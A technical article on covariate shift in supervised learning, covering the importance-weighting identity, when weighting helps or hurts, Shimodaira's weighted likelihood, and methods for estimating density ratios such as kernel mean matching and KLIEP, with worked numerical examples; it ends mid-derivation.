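# Covariate shift adaptation and the limits of learning without assumptions about the shift

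## The problem of training on one input distribution and predicting on another

In supervised learning, an algorithm uses inputs with their correct labels to produce a rule for labelling new inputs. The textbook theory assumes that the examples and the new inputs come from the same probability distribution. The most basic violation of this assumption is covariate shift, in which the distribution of the inputs (covariates) changes between training and use but the relation between an input and its label stays the same. *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation* (Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller, 2007) traces the term to a 2000 paper by Hidetoshi Shimodaira and describes the problem as plausible in spam filtering, bioinformatics and brain-computer interfaces, among other fields.

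Amos Storkey's opening chapter in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, describes a model that estimates a person's risk of lung cancer in five years' time from their recent smoking habits. A public smoking ban then changes the population's habits, but the risk that goes with any given habit stays the same (Storkey sets aside passive smoking and other complications). *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) gives a similar example in which two hospitals may serve patients with quite different demographics, but the same symptoms indicate the same disease in both.

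### Source, target and the kinds of shift

Let x be an input and y its label. The source distribution, S, produces the labelled training data. People will use and judge the model on the target distribution, T, but usually have only unlabelled inputs from it. Let p_S(x) and p_T(x) be the probabilities (or densities) of an input under each distribution. The labelling rule is the conditional probability p(y|x), which can include chance, since two patients with identical records may have different outcomes. Covariate shift means that p_S(x) and p_T(x) differ while p_S(y|x) = p_T(y|x) for every x.

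In label shift, labels become more or less common but the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same, as when a disease spreads without changing its symptoms. When the labelling rule changes, p(y|x) changes, so the same input now gets a different label. Storkey's longer list includes domain shift, a change in how inputs are measured, and sample selection bias, where an unknown process rejects some examples. The most general shift listed in *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators* (2026) is joint shift, where inputs and labels may change together without restriction. Weighting methods for joint shift typically need a small labelled sample from the target distribution.

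Picking covariate shift from such a list is a judgement about the world, and the available data seldom settle whether it is right. The learner has no target labels, and even those might not settle the question. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) point out in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that when the space of possible inputs is much larger than both samples, the same input will rarely appear in both. Almost any pattern of labels is then consistent with an unchanged labelling rule.

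### What the ordinary guarantee promises

Even when S and T are the same distribution, an algorithm cannot pick freely among all conceivable rules. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014) describes a rule that memorises the training labels and answers 0 everywhere else. It makes no errors on the training data, but in their example it is wrong on half of all new inputs. The usual remedy is to fix in advance a set of predictors, called the hypothesis class H, from which the algorithm must choose. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) then selects the predictor in H with the lowest average loss on the training data. The loss scores a single prediction, commonly 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and the risk of a predictor is its average loss over a whole distribution.

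Samples are random, so any guarantee about the result needs two tolerances, an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ. Agnostic PAC learning requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a predictor chosen using at least n(ε, δ) independent examples has an error no more than ε above that of the best predictor in H. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and "agnostic" means that H need not contain a perfect predictor.

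The sample size n(ε, δ) may depend on H but not on the distribution. As Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026) put it in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, a single sample size has to suffice for every distribution that might generate the data. Such a guarantee is called distribution-free, and it is useful in practice because someone who does not know the distribution could not work out a sample size that depended on it.

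Some classes have no such guarantee. Whether a class H has one depends on its VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, which is the largest number of points that H can label in every possible way. Threshold rules on a line, which output 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it, have dimension 1, because no threshold can label the left of two points 0 and the right one 1. Intervals have dimension 2, and rectangles with sides parallel to the axes have dimension 4. If the dimension is infinite, then for any sample size there is a set of twice as many points that H can label in every possible way, so the labels on one half carry no information about the other half. If the dimension is a finite number d, ERM succeeds with a sample of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε². If the problem is also realizable, so that some predictor in H makes no errors, the ε² becomes ε, up to a logarithmic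 factor.

This part of the theory is nearly complete. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) traces the agnostic bounds from Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1974) to Talagrand (1994), whose work removed a leftover logarithmic factor for ERM. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (2026) determines the required sample size, up to constant factors, for every fixed value of the best attainable error.

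All of this assumes that the training and test distributions are the same, and the proof for thresholds shows where the assumption enters. Suppose a true threshold labels every point correctly, and a strip on each side of it holds 5% of the probability. If each strip contains a training example, ERM must place its threshold between those two examples, so its error is at most 5%. A sample of n examples misses a given strip with probability 0.95 to the power n. With 74 examples, the chance of missing at least one strip is below 5% for any distribution.

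If the labelling rule stays the same but the target distribution differs from the source, the strip that holds 5% of source probability might hold 60% of target probability. The same 74 examples would then allow a threshold that errs on as much as 60% of target inputs. The sample does little to rule out errors in regions where source inputs are rare, even if many of the target inputs the user cares about fall there.

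### The weighting identity

That mismatch suggests a correction: count each source example more heavily if its input is common under T and rare under S. Write ℓ(h(x), y) for the loss of a predictor h, and R_T(h) for its target risk. By definition,

R_T(h) = Σ p_T(x) p_T(y|x) ℓ(h(x), y),

where the sum runs over all inputs and labels (an integral, if the inputs are continuous). Under covariate shift the labelling rule is the same in both distributions, so p_S(y|x) can replace p_T(y|x):

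R_T(h) = Σ p_T(x) p_S(y|x) ℓ(h(x), y).

This is the first place where the derivation uses an assumption. Next, multiply and divide each term by p_S(x):

R_T(h) = Σ p_S(x) p_S(y|x) · [p_T(x)/p_S(x)] · ℓ(h(x), y).

The second assumption enters here, because the division makes sense only where p_S(x) is above zero. The support of a distribution is the region of inputs to which it gives probability. Overlap is the condition that every region with target probability also has source probability, and Rosenberg (2021), in the lecture slides *Covariate Shift*, states it as a premise of the theorem. The ratio in the brackets is the importance weight, or density ratio, w(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x). What remains is an average over the source:

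R_T(h) = source average of w(x) · ℓ(h(x), y).

Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, connect importance weighting to importance sampling, a technique in computational statistics that estimates an average under one distribution using draws from another. For a fixed predictor, the expected value of the weighted average loss over n source examples equals the target risk. The expected value of the unweighted average is the source risk, so plain ERM minimizes an estimate of the wrong quantity. This identity takes the weights as given. Sugiyama and colleagues, for instance, assume in their theory that w(x) is finite and known at every training input, but in practice it has to be estimated.

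### Two groups

Suppose a population has two groups, A and B. The source is 90% A and 10% B, and the target is half A and half B. Each group's labelling rule is the same in the source and the target. We can choose between two classifiers.

| | Error on A | Error on B | Source error | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 5% | 40% | 8.5% | 22.5% |
| Classifier 2 | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% |

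Classifier 1 is the better choice on the source, where its error is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40% = 8.5%, but much the worse choice on the target, where its error is 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 40% = 22.5%. More source data would only make ERM more certain to choose classifier 1.

The weights are 0.5/0.9 = 0.556 for members of A and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for members of B. Suppose the training set has 1,000 people, 900 from A and 100 from B, and errors occur at their expected rates. Classifier 1 then makes 45 errors in A and 40 in B. After weighting, these count as 45 × 0.556 + 40 × 5 = 225 errors in 1,000, or 22.5%. Classifier 2 makes 108 errors in A and 12 in B, which count as 60 + 60 = 120, or 12%. Both percentages match the classifiers' error rates on the target distribution, so source data alone, with the right weights, are enough to rank the classifiers correctly.

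Of the 225 weighted errors, 200 come from 40 people. Because the weights in B are large, one more or one fewer error there changes the estimate by half a percentage point, nine times as much as an error in A.

### A group that the source lacks

Suppose the target also contains a third group, C, that never occurs in the source, so that the target is 40% A, 40% B and 20% C. The weights for A and B become 0.444 and 4. For C, the formula divides 0.2 by zero, and the source has no examples of C to weight anyway. The weighted source errors are 18% for classifier 1 and 9.6% for classifier 2. These figures are correct for the part of the target that the source covers, but they leave out C.

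Depending on its errors in C, classifier 1 has a true target error between 18% and 38%, and classifier 2 has one between 9.6% and 29.6%. The ranges overlap, so we can't tell which classifier is better. Changing the weights on A and B does not help, because any weighted average of a classifier's errors there is the same whether it gets all of C right or all of it wrong. Rescaling the weights to average 1 again would give the old figures of 22.5% and 12%, but only by guessing that each classifier's error rate in C is the average of its rates in A and B.

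Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, prove in general that the weighted source risk equals the target risk if the source support covers the target support. If part of the target support lies outside the source support, the weighted risk is at most the target risk, and strictly lower if the loss is always positive.

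Four squares in a two-by-two grid illustrate the danger. The target covers all four squares, and the source covers only the left two, where the upper square is red and the lower one blue. In one version the right-hand squares repeat this pattern, and in the other they reverse it. The weight is 1/2 everywhere on the left in both versions, so weighting does not change which classifier looks best. A horizontal boundary fits the source perfectly. Extended to the right, it also fits the target perfectly in the first version, but in the second it does no better than random guessing.

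A better algorithm could not solve this problem with the same data. The source examples and unlabelled target inputs have identical distributions in the two versions, but the correct labels differ at every point on the right-hand side. Any classifier must therefore misclassify at least a quarter of the target in at least one version. Sugiyama and colleagues accordingly limit their subject to what they call "weak" extrapolation, into regions where training examples are few but not absent.

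### Which shifts permit a promise

Requiring overlap prevents division by zero, but by itself it solves little else. If group C has a source probability of one in a million, overlap holds, the weight for C is 200,000, and the identity is exactly true. Yet a training set of 1,000 people will contain nobody from C about 99.9% of the time, which leaves the user with the same problem as in the previous example. Some of Ben-David and colleagues' counterexamples lack overlap, but they similarly note that giving the missing points a very small source probability would fix this without changing the outcome.

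Ben-David and colleagues formalize the question of which shifts allow an algorithm to guarantee low target error. A learner receives n labelled examples from S and m unlabelled inputs from T. It succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its target error is within ε of the lowest target error in H. A condition on S, T and H suffices for adaptation if one learner, with n and m depending only on ε and δ, succeeds on every pair of distributions that meets the condition. They prove that covariate shift alone does not suffice. They also want a specialist in the field of application to be able to judge whether a condition plausibly holds for the task at hand. In their view, very few of the assumptions then in use met their requirements.

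For any single pair of source and target distributions with overlap, the weighted average approaches the target risk as the source sample grows, but the sample size needed depends on the pair. A thousand examples may be plenty when B makes up a tenth of the source but far too few when C makes up a millionth of it. A distribution-free guarantee requires a sample size chosen before anyone knows which case applies.

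## Weighting the training data, and when a model needs it (2000)

Survey statisticians were correcting samples with weights long before machine learning researchers did. In 1952 Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson showed how to estimate a population total when some people are more likely than others to enter the sample. Each sampled person counts for 1 divided by their chance of selection, so a farmer with a 1 in 50 chance stands for 50 farmers. If that chance depends only on the recorded inputs x, then p_S(x) is proportional to p_T(x) times the chance of selection, so the importance weight w(x) equals the survey weight up to a constant factor.

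The economist James Heckman studied a harder case in 1979. Wage data cover only people with jobs, and the decision to take a job may depend on unrecorded factors that also affect wages. The labelling rule then differs between the sample and the population, and no weight on x can correct the difference. Heckman modelled the decision to work and added a correction term to the wage equation. Sugiyama and colleagues note that this kind of sample selection bias may also include a form of covariate shift. It reduces to covariate shift when selection depends on x alone.

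### The weighted likelihood

Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, brought the survey weights to prediction. The paper concerns parametric models, which give a formula p_θ(y|x) for the probability of a label and leave a parameter θ, usually a list of numbers, for the data to settle. Maximum likelihood picks the θ that makes the observed labels most probable, which is the same as ERM with the loss −log p_θ(y|x). Shimodaira's estimator weights each term:

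θ̂ = the θ that maximizes Σ w(x_i) log p_θ(y_i|x_i).

With any other loss in place of the log-likelihood, the same recipe is importance-weighted ERM.

At a given input x, the average log loss of θ exceeds its lowest possible value by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true labelling rule and the model's. This divergence measures the gap between two distributions and is zero only when they agree. The user wants the θ with the smallest average divergence over the target inputs, which the weighted estimator approaches as the sample grows. Unweighted maximum likelihood instead approaches the θ with the smallest average over the source inputs, which can be a different θ.

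If the model is misspecified, no θ matches the true conditional distribution at every input, so any fit is a compromise between inputs. Unweighted maximum likelihood favours the inputs that are common in the source, and therefore converges to the wrong parameter for the target distribution.

If the model is correct, some θ* makes it match the true conditional distribution of outputs at every input. This θ* therefore minimizes the average gap between the model and the true distribution under every input distribution (Tian, 2024, *Lecture 3*). Unweighted maximum likelihood then converges to θ* despite the shift, provided that the source inputs vary enough to determine θ*.

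Shimodaira also compared weight functions. In large samples, the best choice is w(x) itself for a misspecified model and no weighting for a correct one. In moderate samples, the best choice is somewhere between the two, so Shimodaira used a family of flattened weights, w(x)^α with α between 0 and 1. Setting α = 0 weights every example equally, and α = 1 gives the full importance weight.

### A straight line fitted to a curve

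Suppose the input x can be 0, 1 or 2 and the average label is x², so the three averages are 0, 1 and 4. Labels vary around these averages with variance 4. The three inputs have probabilities 72%, 20% and 8% in the source and 8%, 20% and 72% in the target, so the weights are 1/9, 1 and 9. The model is a straight line, so it cannot match all three averages.

For normally distributed noise of constant variance, weighted maximum likelihood is weighted least squares. Sugiyama and colleagues give the solution in closed form:

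θ̂ = (XᵀD^αX)⁻¹ XᵀD^αy,

where X holds the inputs with a column of ones for the intercept, y holds the labels, and D is a diagonal matrix of the weights. To keep the arithmetic exact, let each sample contain the three inputs in exactly their source proportions (18, 5 and 2 in a sample of 25), so that only the labels are random. The errors below are expected squared distances between the fitted line and the true curve, averaged over the target.

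| α | Line approached | Error from misfit | Error from noise | Total, n = 25 | Total, n = 100 | Total, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.67x − 0.08 | 0.46 | 24.8/n | 1.45 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| 1/2 | 2.00x − 0.29 | 0.17 | 29.8/n | 1.36 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 2.33x − 0.74 | 0.12 | 36.4/n | 1.58 | 0.48 | 0.15 |

As α increases, the line gets steeper and its value at x = 2, where most target inputs lie, rises from 3.26 to 3.71 to 3.92, approaching the true value of 4. The fit at x = 0 gets worse, but few target inputs are there. Even with full weights, an error of 0.12 remains because no straight line can do better on this target.

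Full weighting makes the fit noisier, as the noise column shows. In a sample of 25, it makes the two examples at x = 2 count as 18, so the fit depends heavily on two noisy labels. At that sample size, the fully weighted line is worse than the unweighted one, and α = 1/2 is better than both. With 1,000 examples, the noise hardly matters and full weighting is best.

If the true averages were 0, 2 and 4, the line would be a correct model. The misfit column would then be zero throughout, and the noise column would not change. The unweighted fit would be best at every sample size, and full weighting would need 47% more examples to match it.

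Flattening the weights to w^α is like training on inputs with density proportional to p_S^(1−α) · p_T^α, a geometric mixture of source and target. With α = 1/2 in the example above, the three inputs count in the ratio 24 : 20 : 24. *Information Geometrically Generalized Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Kimura and Hino, 2023) uses this interpretation to place several weighting schemes in one family. Kimura and Hino also fitted a line to a noisy parabola, using 1,000 source inputs centred on 0 and target inputs centred on −5. The mean squared error on the target was 160 without weights, 34 with full weights and 31 with flattened weights.

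Another way to limit the weights is to use the relative weight w/(1 − β + βw), which never exceeds 1/β, however rare the input is in the source. Kimura and Hino describe it in their later survey and credit it to Yamada and colleagues.

### A criterion for choosing the exponent

The best α depends on the curvature, the noise and the sample size, and the user knows only the sample size. Sugiyama and colleagues fitted a line to another curve using 150 source examples. Setting α = 0.5 worked very well for the sample they plotted, but the best value changed from sample to sample.

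An obvious method is to fit the model at several values of α and keep the fit with the highest weighted log-likelihood on the training data. It fails, because the fit with α = 1 maximizes exactly that quantity and would win every time. The training data flatter a model that has already adapted to their noise. Shimodaira's information criterion, in the form that Kimura and Hino restate, adds a penalty for this:

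IC(α) = −2 Σ w(x_i) log p_θ̂(y_i|x_i) + 2 Tr(J H⁻¹),

where θ̂ is the estimate obtained with exponent α and Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Write g for the gradient of log p_θ(y|x) with respect to θ. Then J is the source average of w^(1+α) · g gᵀ, and H is the source average of w^α times the matrix of second derivatives of −log p_θ(y|x). The user computes the criterion for a range of exponents and takes the α with the lowest value. Divided by 2n, it estimates the expected target loss with a bias that shrinks faster than 1/n.

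The exponent in J is 1 + α because each example has weight w^α in the fit and weight w in the criterion. If all weights are 1 and the model is correct, J equals H and the trace is the number of parameters, which gives the Akaike information criterion. For a line, the trace would then be 2. In the three-point example, if the relation were truly linear and the noise variance known, the trace would be 6.2, 8.1 and 9.1 for α = 0, 1/2 and 1, so the penalty counteracts the built-in advantage of the larger exponents.

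The *LSIC HOME PAGE* offers programs for the least-squares case dated December 1997, nearly three years before the paper appeared. The criterion assumes the weights are known and requires a parametric likelihood whose derivatives can be worked out. A later Bayesian criterion from Iba and Yano (2021), in *Posterior Covariance Information Criterion for Weighted Inference*, avoids separate algebra for each model by computing the penalty from a single simulation run. In their test, which fitted a line to a curve with 50 training points, their criterion closely followed the change in target error as the exponent varied, while a standard criterion that ignores the shift did not. Cross-validation with weighted losses, covered in a later section, also works for other losses and models.

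### When the model is correct

Shimodaira proved that the unweighted estimator is best for a correct model, but only in the limit of infinite data and only among weighted likelihood estimators. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to finite samples and to all estimators.

Their bound uses the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how steeply the average log loss rises as the parameter moves away from its true value. Call it I_S for source inputs and I_T for target inputs. Under regularity conditions, and once n passes a certain threshold, the unweighted estimator satisfies

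excess target loss ≤ c · Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) · log(d/δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − 2δ, where d is the number of parameters and c is a fixed constant. The matrix I_S⁻¹ measures how uncertain the source data leave each direction of the parameter, and I_T measures how much a mistake in that direction costs on the target. Without a shift the trace is simply d. For the straight line in the three-point example it is 6.2 instead of 2, so the shift roughly triples the data requirement even for a correct model.

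There is also a lower bound of the same form. For any estimator, even one built with exact knowledge of both input distributions, the expected excess loss is at least Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/(50n) for some parameter in the range under study. Unlabelled target data can therefore improve on plain maximum likelihood here by at most a constant factor, apart from the logarithm in the upper bound.

Neither bound requires bounded weights. Suppose a linear regression has ten independent standard normal inputs in the source, and the target has the same spread but a mean shifted by a distance of 3. Ge and colleagues show that the trace is then 3² + 10 = 19, less than double its value without a shift. The weights in this problem have no upper limit, and with them Shimodaira's large-sample variance formula for the weighted estimator gives about 103,000 instead of 19. Someone who weighted this regression as a precaution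 would therefore need more than 5,000 times as much data. The guarantee for the unweighted fit holds only once n passes a threshold, which grows like d³ for large shifts in linear regression.

For misspecified models, the same paper proves that the unweighted estimator can converge to the wrong parameter in cases where the weighted one converges to the right one. It also gives a finite-sample bound for the weighted estimator, which requires a cap on the weights and replaces Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) with a weighted counterpart. The evidence that weighting is the best possible method is weaker here, because the matching lower bound covers only specially constructed distributions and models, while the one for correct models covers every case that meets the conditions.

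### Kernel methods

A straight-line model is easily misspecified. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) examined kernel ridge regression, which can range from linear models to very flexible ones. The user chooses a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two inputs and determines the space of candidate functions. The method then selects the function in that space with the lowest sum of squared error and a complexity penalty.

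They found the same division as in parametric models. As the sample grows and the penalty shrinks at a suitable rate, the fit approaches the function in the space closest to the true one, where closeness is averaged over inputs and the weights set how much each input counts. If the space contains the true function, the fit approaches it under any weighting. Otherwise, the unweighted fit approaches the best function in the space for the source, and the weighted fit approaches the best one for the target.

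Gogolashvili and colleagues list several kernels that can leave out the true function in this sense: linear and polynomial kernels, approximations built from a fixed number of random features, kernels that correspond to neural networks of finite width, and additive kernels, which rule out interactions between inputs. The Gaussian kernel is different because its functions can approximate any target function as closely as desired, so a best approximation exists only if the space already contains the true function. Their theorem assumes that a best approximation exists, so for Gaussian kernels it covers only correct models and leaves open what happens when the true function is too rough to belong to the space.

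They also measure how quickly the weighted fit converges. Its error is of order

n^(−r/(2r + b(1−q) + q)),

where r, from 1/2 to 1, is the smoothness of the function being estimated, b, from 0 to 1, is the size of the function space, and q, from 0 to 1, describes how heavy the upper tail of the weights is. Bounded weights have q = 0 and give the same rate as ordinary kernel regression without a shift. With r = 1 and b = 1/2, reducing the error to a tenth then takes about 316 times as much data. With the heaviest tail that the theorem allows, q = 1, it takes 1,000 times as much.

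### Can a richer model replace the weights?

If weights matter only for misspecified models, a user might avoid weighting by choosing a model flexible enough to be nearly correct. Ge and colleagues lean towards this view, arguing that modern models have so many parameters that they are approximately well specified. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues had already reported this objection to weighting in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* (2008). They replied that very complex models have huge variance and that choosing a suitable complexity itself requires weights.

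The three-point example supports both the objection and the first reply. A parabola is a correct model there, and weighting has no effect on it because it passes through the average label at each of the three inputs. Its error is 40.4/n, where n is the number of examples. With 1,000 examples the error is 0.04, far below what any straight line can reach. With 100 it is 0.40, slightly better than the best line in the table, and with 25 it is 1.62, worse than all three lines. The parabola has only one more parameter than a line, but with ten input variables a full quadratic has 66 parameters and a linear model has 11.

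Whether a model is close enough to correct to go without weights also depends on the sample size, because the error from misfit stays the same as data accumulate while the error from noise shrinks. In the example, the unweighted line is more accurate than the fully weighted one up to a sample of about 34. If the curve bent only a tenth as much, the unweighted line would be more accurate up to about 3,400.

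Even a correct model can benefit from weights if it is flexible enough. Ge and colleagues report that Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2023) proved that unweighted fitting can fall short of the best attainable accuracy in infinite-dimensional kernel models that contain the true function. A weighted fit with the largest weights cut off attains the best rate when the weights are unbounded but their squares have a finite average. The theorem about plain maximum likelihood assumes a fixed number of parameters, so it does not carry over to every model that contains the truth.

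In experiments with flexible models, weighting has sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. Kimura and Hino trained support vector machines with a Gaussian kernel on public datasets, which they split artificially so that they knew the weights exactly. Full weighting cut the average error rate from 33.5% to 22.1% on a credit dataset and from 45.2% to 39.9% on a heart-disease dataset, but raised it from 38.3% to 41.2% on a breast-cancer dataset and from 33.2% to 37.2% on a diabetes dataset. Each figure is an average of only ten trials, with a large spread. Flattened weights did at least as well as both full weighting and no weighting on all four datasets, but Kimura and Hino chose the flattening exponent using the test labels, so the result shows only that a good exponent existed. A later section covers the separate dispute over whether weights still matter for deep neural networks.

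The second reply is harder to answer. Someone has to choose between the line and the parabola, or between values of α, usually by comparing errors on held-out source data. In the three-point example, that comparison favours α = 0 among the lines at every sample size, because the unweighted line is by construction the best one for the source. With 1,000 examples, its target error is 0.49, although 0.15 was achievable. *Conditional Akaike information under covariate shift with application to small area estimation* (2015) describes a related problem. Most criteria of Akaike's type assume that the candidate model contains the truth, and this assumption does more harm under covariate shift than without it. In the paper's simulations, a criterion built on that assumption was badly biased for models that were too simple.

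Sugiyama and colleagues conclude that estimating the weights is indispensable under covariate shift. This is slightly too strong, because a user with even a modest number of labelled target examples could compare models on those. Without such labels, a user who trains a flexible model without weights still needs the weights to check whether the model was flexible enough. This check has the same weakness as weighted training. In a sample of 25 from the three-point example, two labels would supply 72% of the total weight in the score.

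## Estimating the weights from unlabelled data (from 2004)

So far we have assumed that the weights are known. In practice, the user has to estimate w(x) from n source inputs and m target inputs. The labels don't help, because the weight depends only on the input distributions.

### Two densities and a division

The most direct way to estimate the weights is to estimate p_S and p_T separately and divide one by the other, but this works poorly when there are many variables. Kernel density estimation, a common way to estimate each density, places a small bump (usually a Gaussian curve) on every sampled point and averages the bumps. It works well if most points have close neighbours, but points get further apart as the number of variables grows. Suppose 100 points are spread evenly over a unit cube. In one dimension, an interval of length 0.01 contains one point on average. In 20 dimensions,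 a cube must span 79% of the range of every variable to contain one. Bumps that wide blur away the detail, and narrower ones leave most of the space empty. Sugiyama and colleagues note that the number of samples needed for a fixed accuracy grows exponentially with the dimension.

Dividing by p_S makes the problem worse because small errors in p_S can produce very large weights, as Huang, Smola and colleagues point out in *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data*. If p_T is 0.02 and p_S is 0.002 at some input, the true weight is 10, but underestimating p_S by 0.0015 gives an estimated weight of 40. If p_S were 0.02 instead, the same error would raise the weight only from 1 to 1.08.

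The two densities can also be much more complicated than their ratio. For example, each density may cover hundreds of related patient measurements, but if two hospitals' patients differ only in their mix of ages, w(x) depends on age alone. Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues tested such a case in 2007 in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift*. Their source had up to 20 independent standard normal variables, and their target was the same except that the first variable had mean 1. The true weight is exp(x₁ − 1/2), however many variables there are. With 100 source and 1,000 target inputs, the error from dividing two density estimates rose sharply with the dimension. Methods that estimated the ratio directly had smaller errors when their settings suited the data.

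### A classifier that tells source from target

One direct method turns the problem into ordinary classification. The user pools the two samples, marks each input as "source" or "target", and trains a classifier to predict the mark. Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama (2009), in *A Least-squares Approach to Direct Importance Estimation*, trace the idea to Qin (1998), Cheng and Chu (2004) and Bickel and colleagues (2007).

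Let c(x) be the probability that an input x from the pool came from the target. By Bayes' rule,

c(x) = m·p_T(x) / (m·p_T(x) + n·p_S(x)).

The odds c(x)/(1 − c(x)) are therefore (m/n)·w(x), which gives the conversion

w(x) = [c(x)/(1 − c(x))] · (n/m).

Suppose there are 1,000 source and 500 target inputs, and the classifier gives x a target probability of 0.8. The odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4, and multiplying by the ratio of sample sizes, 1,000/500 = 2, gives w(x) = 8. The ratio corrects for the pool having half as many target inputs as source inputs. Omitting it would halve every weight and therefore the estimate of the target risk. This would not change which predictor has the lowest weighted loss, but it would change the fit if the user adds a complexity penalty.

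The usual classifier is logistic regression, which models the log odds as a weighted sum of chosen features. Fitting it is a convex problem, so the search cannot get stuck in an inferior local solution. The user can also choose its settings by standard cross-validation, since the correct mark of every input is known.

However, the probabilities have to be accurate, which is a stricter requirement than classifying well. In the example, a probability of 0.98 gives a weight of 98, and 0.99 gives 198. A very flexible classifier might memorise the pool and assign every source input a probability near zero. All the weights would then be close to zero, even if the two distributions were identical.

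### Kernel mean matching

Huang and colleagues proposed a different method, kernel mean matching, in 2006. If the weights are right, the weighted average of any feature over the source sample should be close to its unweighted average over the target sample. The method searches for weights that bring these two averages close together for a very large set of features at once.

Write x_i for the source inputs, z_j for the target inputs and Φ(x) for the list of features. The method chooses weights w_1, …, w_n to minimize

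‖ (1/n) Σ w_i Φ(x_i) − (1/m) Σ Φ(z_j) ‖²,

with every weight between 0 and a cap B, and with an average weight close to 1. The list of features may be infinite, but the computation needs only a kernel k(x, x′), the inner product of two feature lists. Multiplying out the square and dropping constants leaves the quadratic program

minimize ½ Σ w_i w_j k(x_i, x_j) − Σ κ_i w_i, where κ_i = (n/m) Σ k(x_i, z_j).

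The number κ_i is large when x_i has many target inputs nearby, which raises the weight of x_i. The double sum lowers the weights where source inputs are close together, because the total weight for that region is divided among them.

Some kernels, including the Gaussian, have features rich enough to distinguish any two distributions. Huang and colleagues prove that with such a kernel, and with overlap, the true ratio solves the problem when both distributions are known exactly. With samples, the two averages differ even under the true weights, by an amount of order √(B²/n + 1/m). This bound does not depend on the dimension but depends heavily on the cap B. If the cap rises from 1 to 10, the source sample has to be 100 times as large to keep the first term the same. The bound does not guarantee that the computed weights are close to the true ones.

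They tested the method in 23 experiments with artificially biased samples, so that they knew the true selection probabilities. It always improved on unweighted training, and in 13 of the experiments it was the most accurate method, ahead even of weights computed from the true probabilities. (In seven of the 23, selection depended on the label, which breaks the covariate shift assumption.)

One likely reason estimated weights can beat true ones is that they adjust to the sample the user happened to draw. In the earlier example with two groups, suppose a sample of 1,000 contains 120 people from B instead of the expected 100. With the true weights of 0.556 and 5, B would make up 55% of the weighted sample. Matching the averages gives weights of 0.568 and 4.17, and B makes up exactly half, as it does in the target.

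Gretton, Smola and colleagues (2009) found that weighting gave the largest and most consistent gains when the fitted model was simpler than the data might suggest. This agrees with Shimodaira's result that weights matter most for misspecified models.

The method's main practical weakness is that its kernel width is hard to tune. The width determines how close two inputs must be to count as similar, and the results depend on it. The method produces a weight for each source input but no function for weighting new inputs, so users can't choose the width by testing the weights on held-out data. They often set it to the median distance between samples, a rule for which Kanamori and colleagues see no strong justification.

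The user also cannot pick the width that gives the final predictor its lowest cross-validation error. Under covariate shift, ordinary cross-validation estimates the wrong quantity, and correcting it requires the weights the user is trying to estimate.

### KLIEP

The Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure, or KLIEP, avoids this circle. In the 2007 paper, Sugiyama and colleagues model the weight as a function,

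ŵ(x) = Σ a_l φ_l(x), with every a_l ≥ 0,

where each φ_l is a Gaussian bump centred on a target input. They use at most 100 bumps, and they centre them on target inputs because the weight is large, and needs the most detail, where target inputs are common and source inputs rare.

If ŵ were correct, ŵ(x)·p_S(x) would be the target density. KLIEP therefore minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p_T(x) to ŵ(x)·p_S(x). Only one term of this divergence depends on ŵ, namely minus the target average of log ŵ(x), so the problem becomes

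maximize (1/m) Σ log ŵ(z_j), subject to (1/n) Σ ŵ(x_i) = 1.

Without the constraint, the objective could be increased without limit by multiplying ŵ by ever larger numbers. The constraint fixes the total of ŵ over the source inputs, so maximizing the objective concentrates ŵ where the target inputs are. The problem is convex, and many of the coefficients a_l tend to be zero in the solution.

The method tunes itself as follows:

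1. Split the target inputs into, say, five parts.
2. For each candidate width, fit ŵ on four parts together with all the source inputs.
3. Compute the average of log ŵ on the part left out, and repeat until each part has been left out once.
4. Take the width with the highest average and refit on all the target inputs.

The procedure uses neither labels nor the final predictor. It also doesn't split the source sample, which is useful when labelled data are scarce and unlabelled target inputs are plentiful. The kernel width matters a great deal. In a one-dimensional illustration, Sugiyama and colleagues found that a small width made the estimated weights fluctuate wildly, while a large one smoothed away the true peak.

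### Least-squares fitting

Kanamori and colleagues kept the same kind of model for ŵ but replaced the logarithm with a squared error. Their method, least-squares importance fitting (LSIF), aims to minimize

½ · source average of (ŵ(x) − w(x))².

This looks impossible to compute, since w is unknown. Expanding the square gives three terms. One is the source average of w², which does not depend on ŵ and can be dropped. Another is the source average of ŵ(x)·w(x), which by the weighting identity equals the target average of ŵ(x). What remains is

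½ · source average of ŵ(x)² − target average of ŵ(x),

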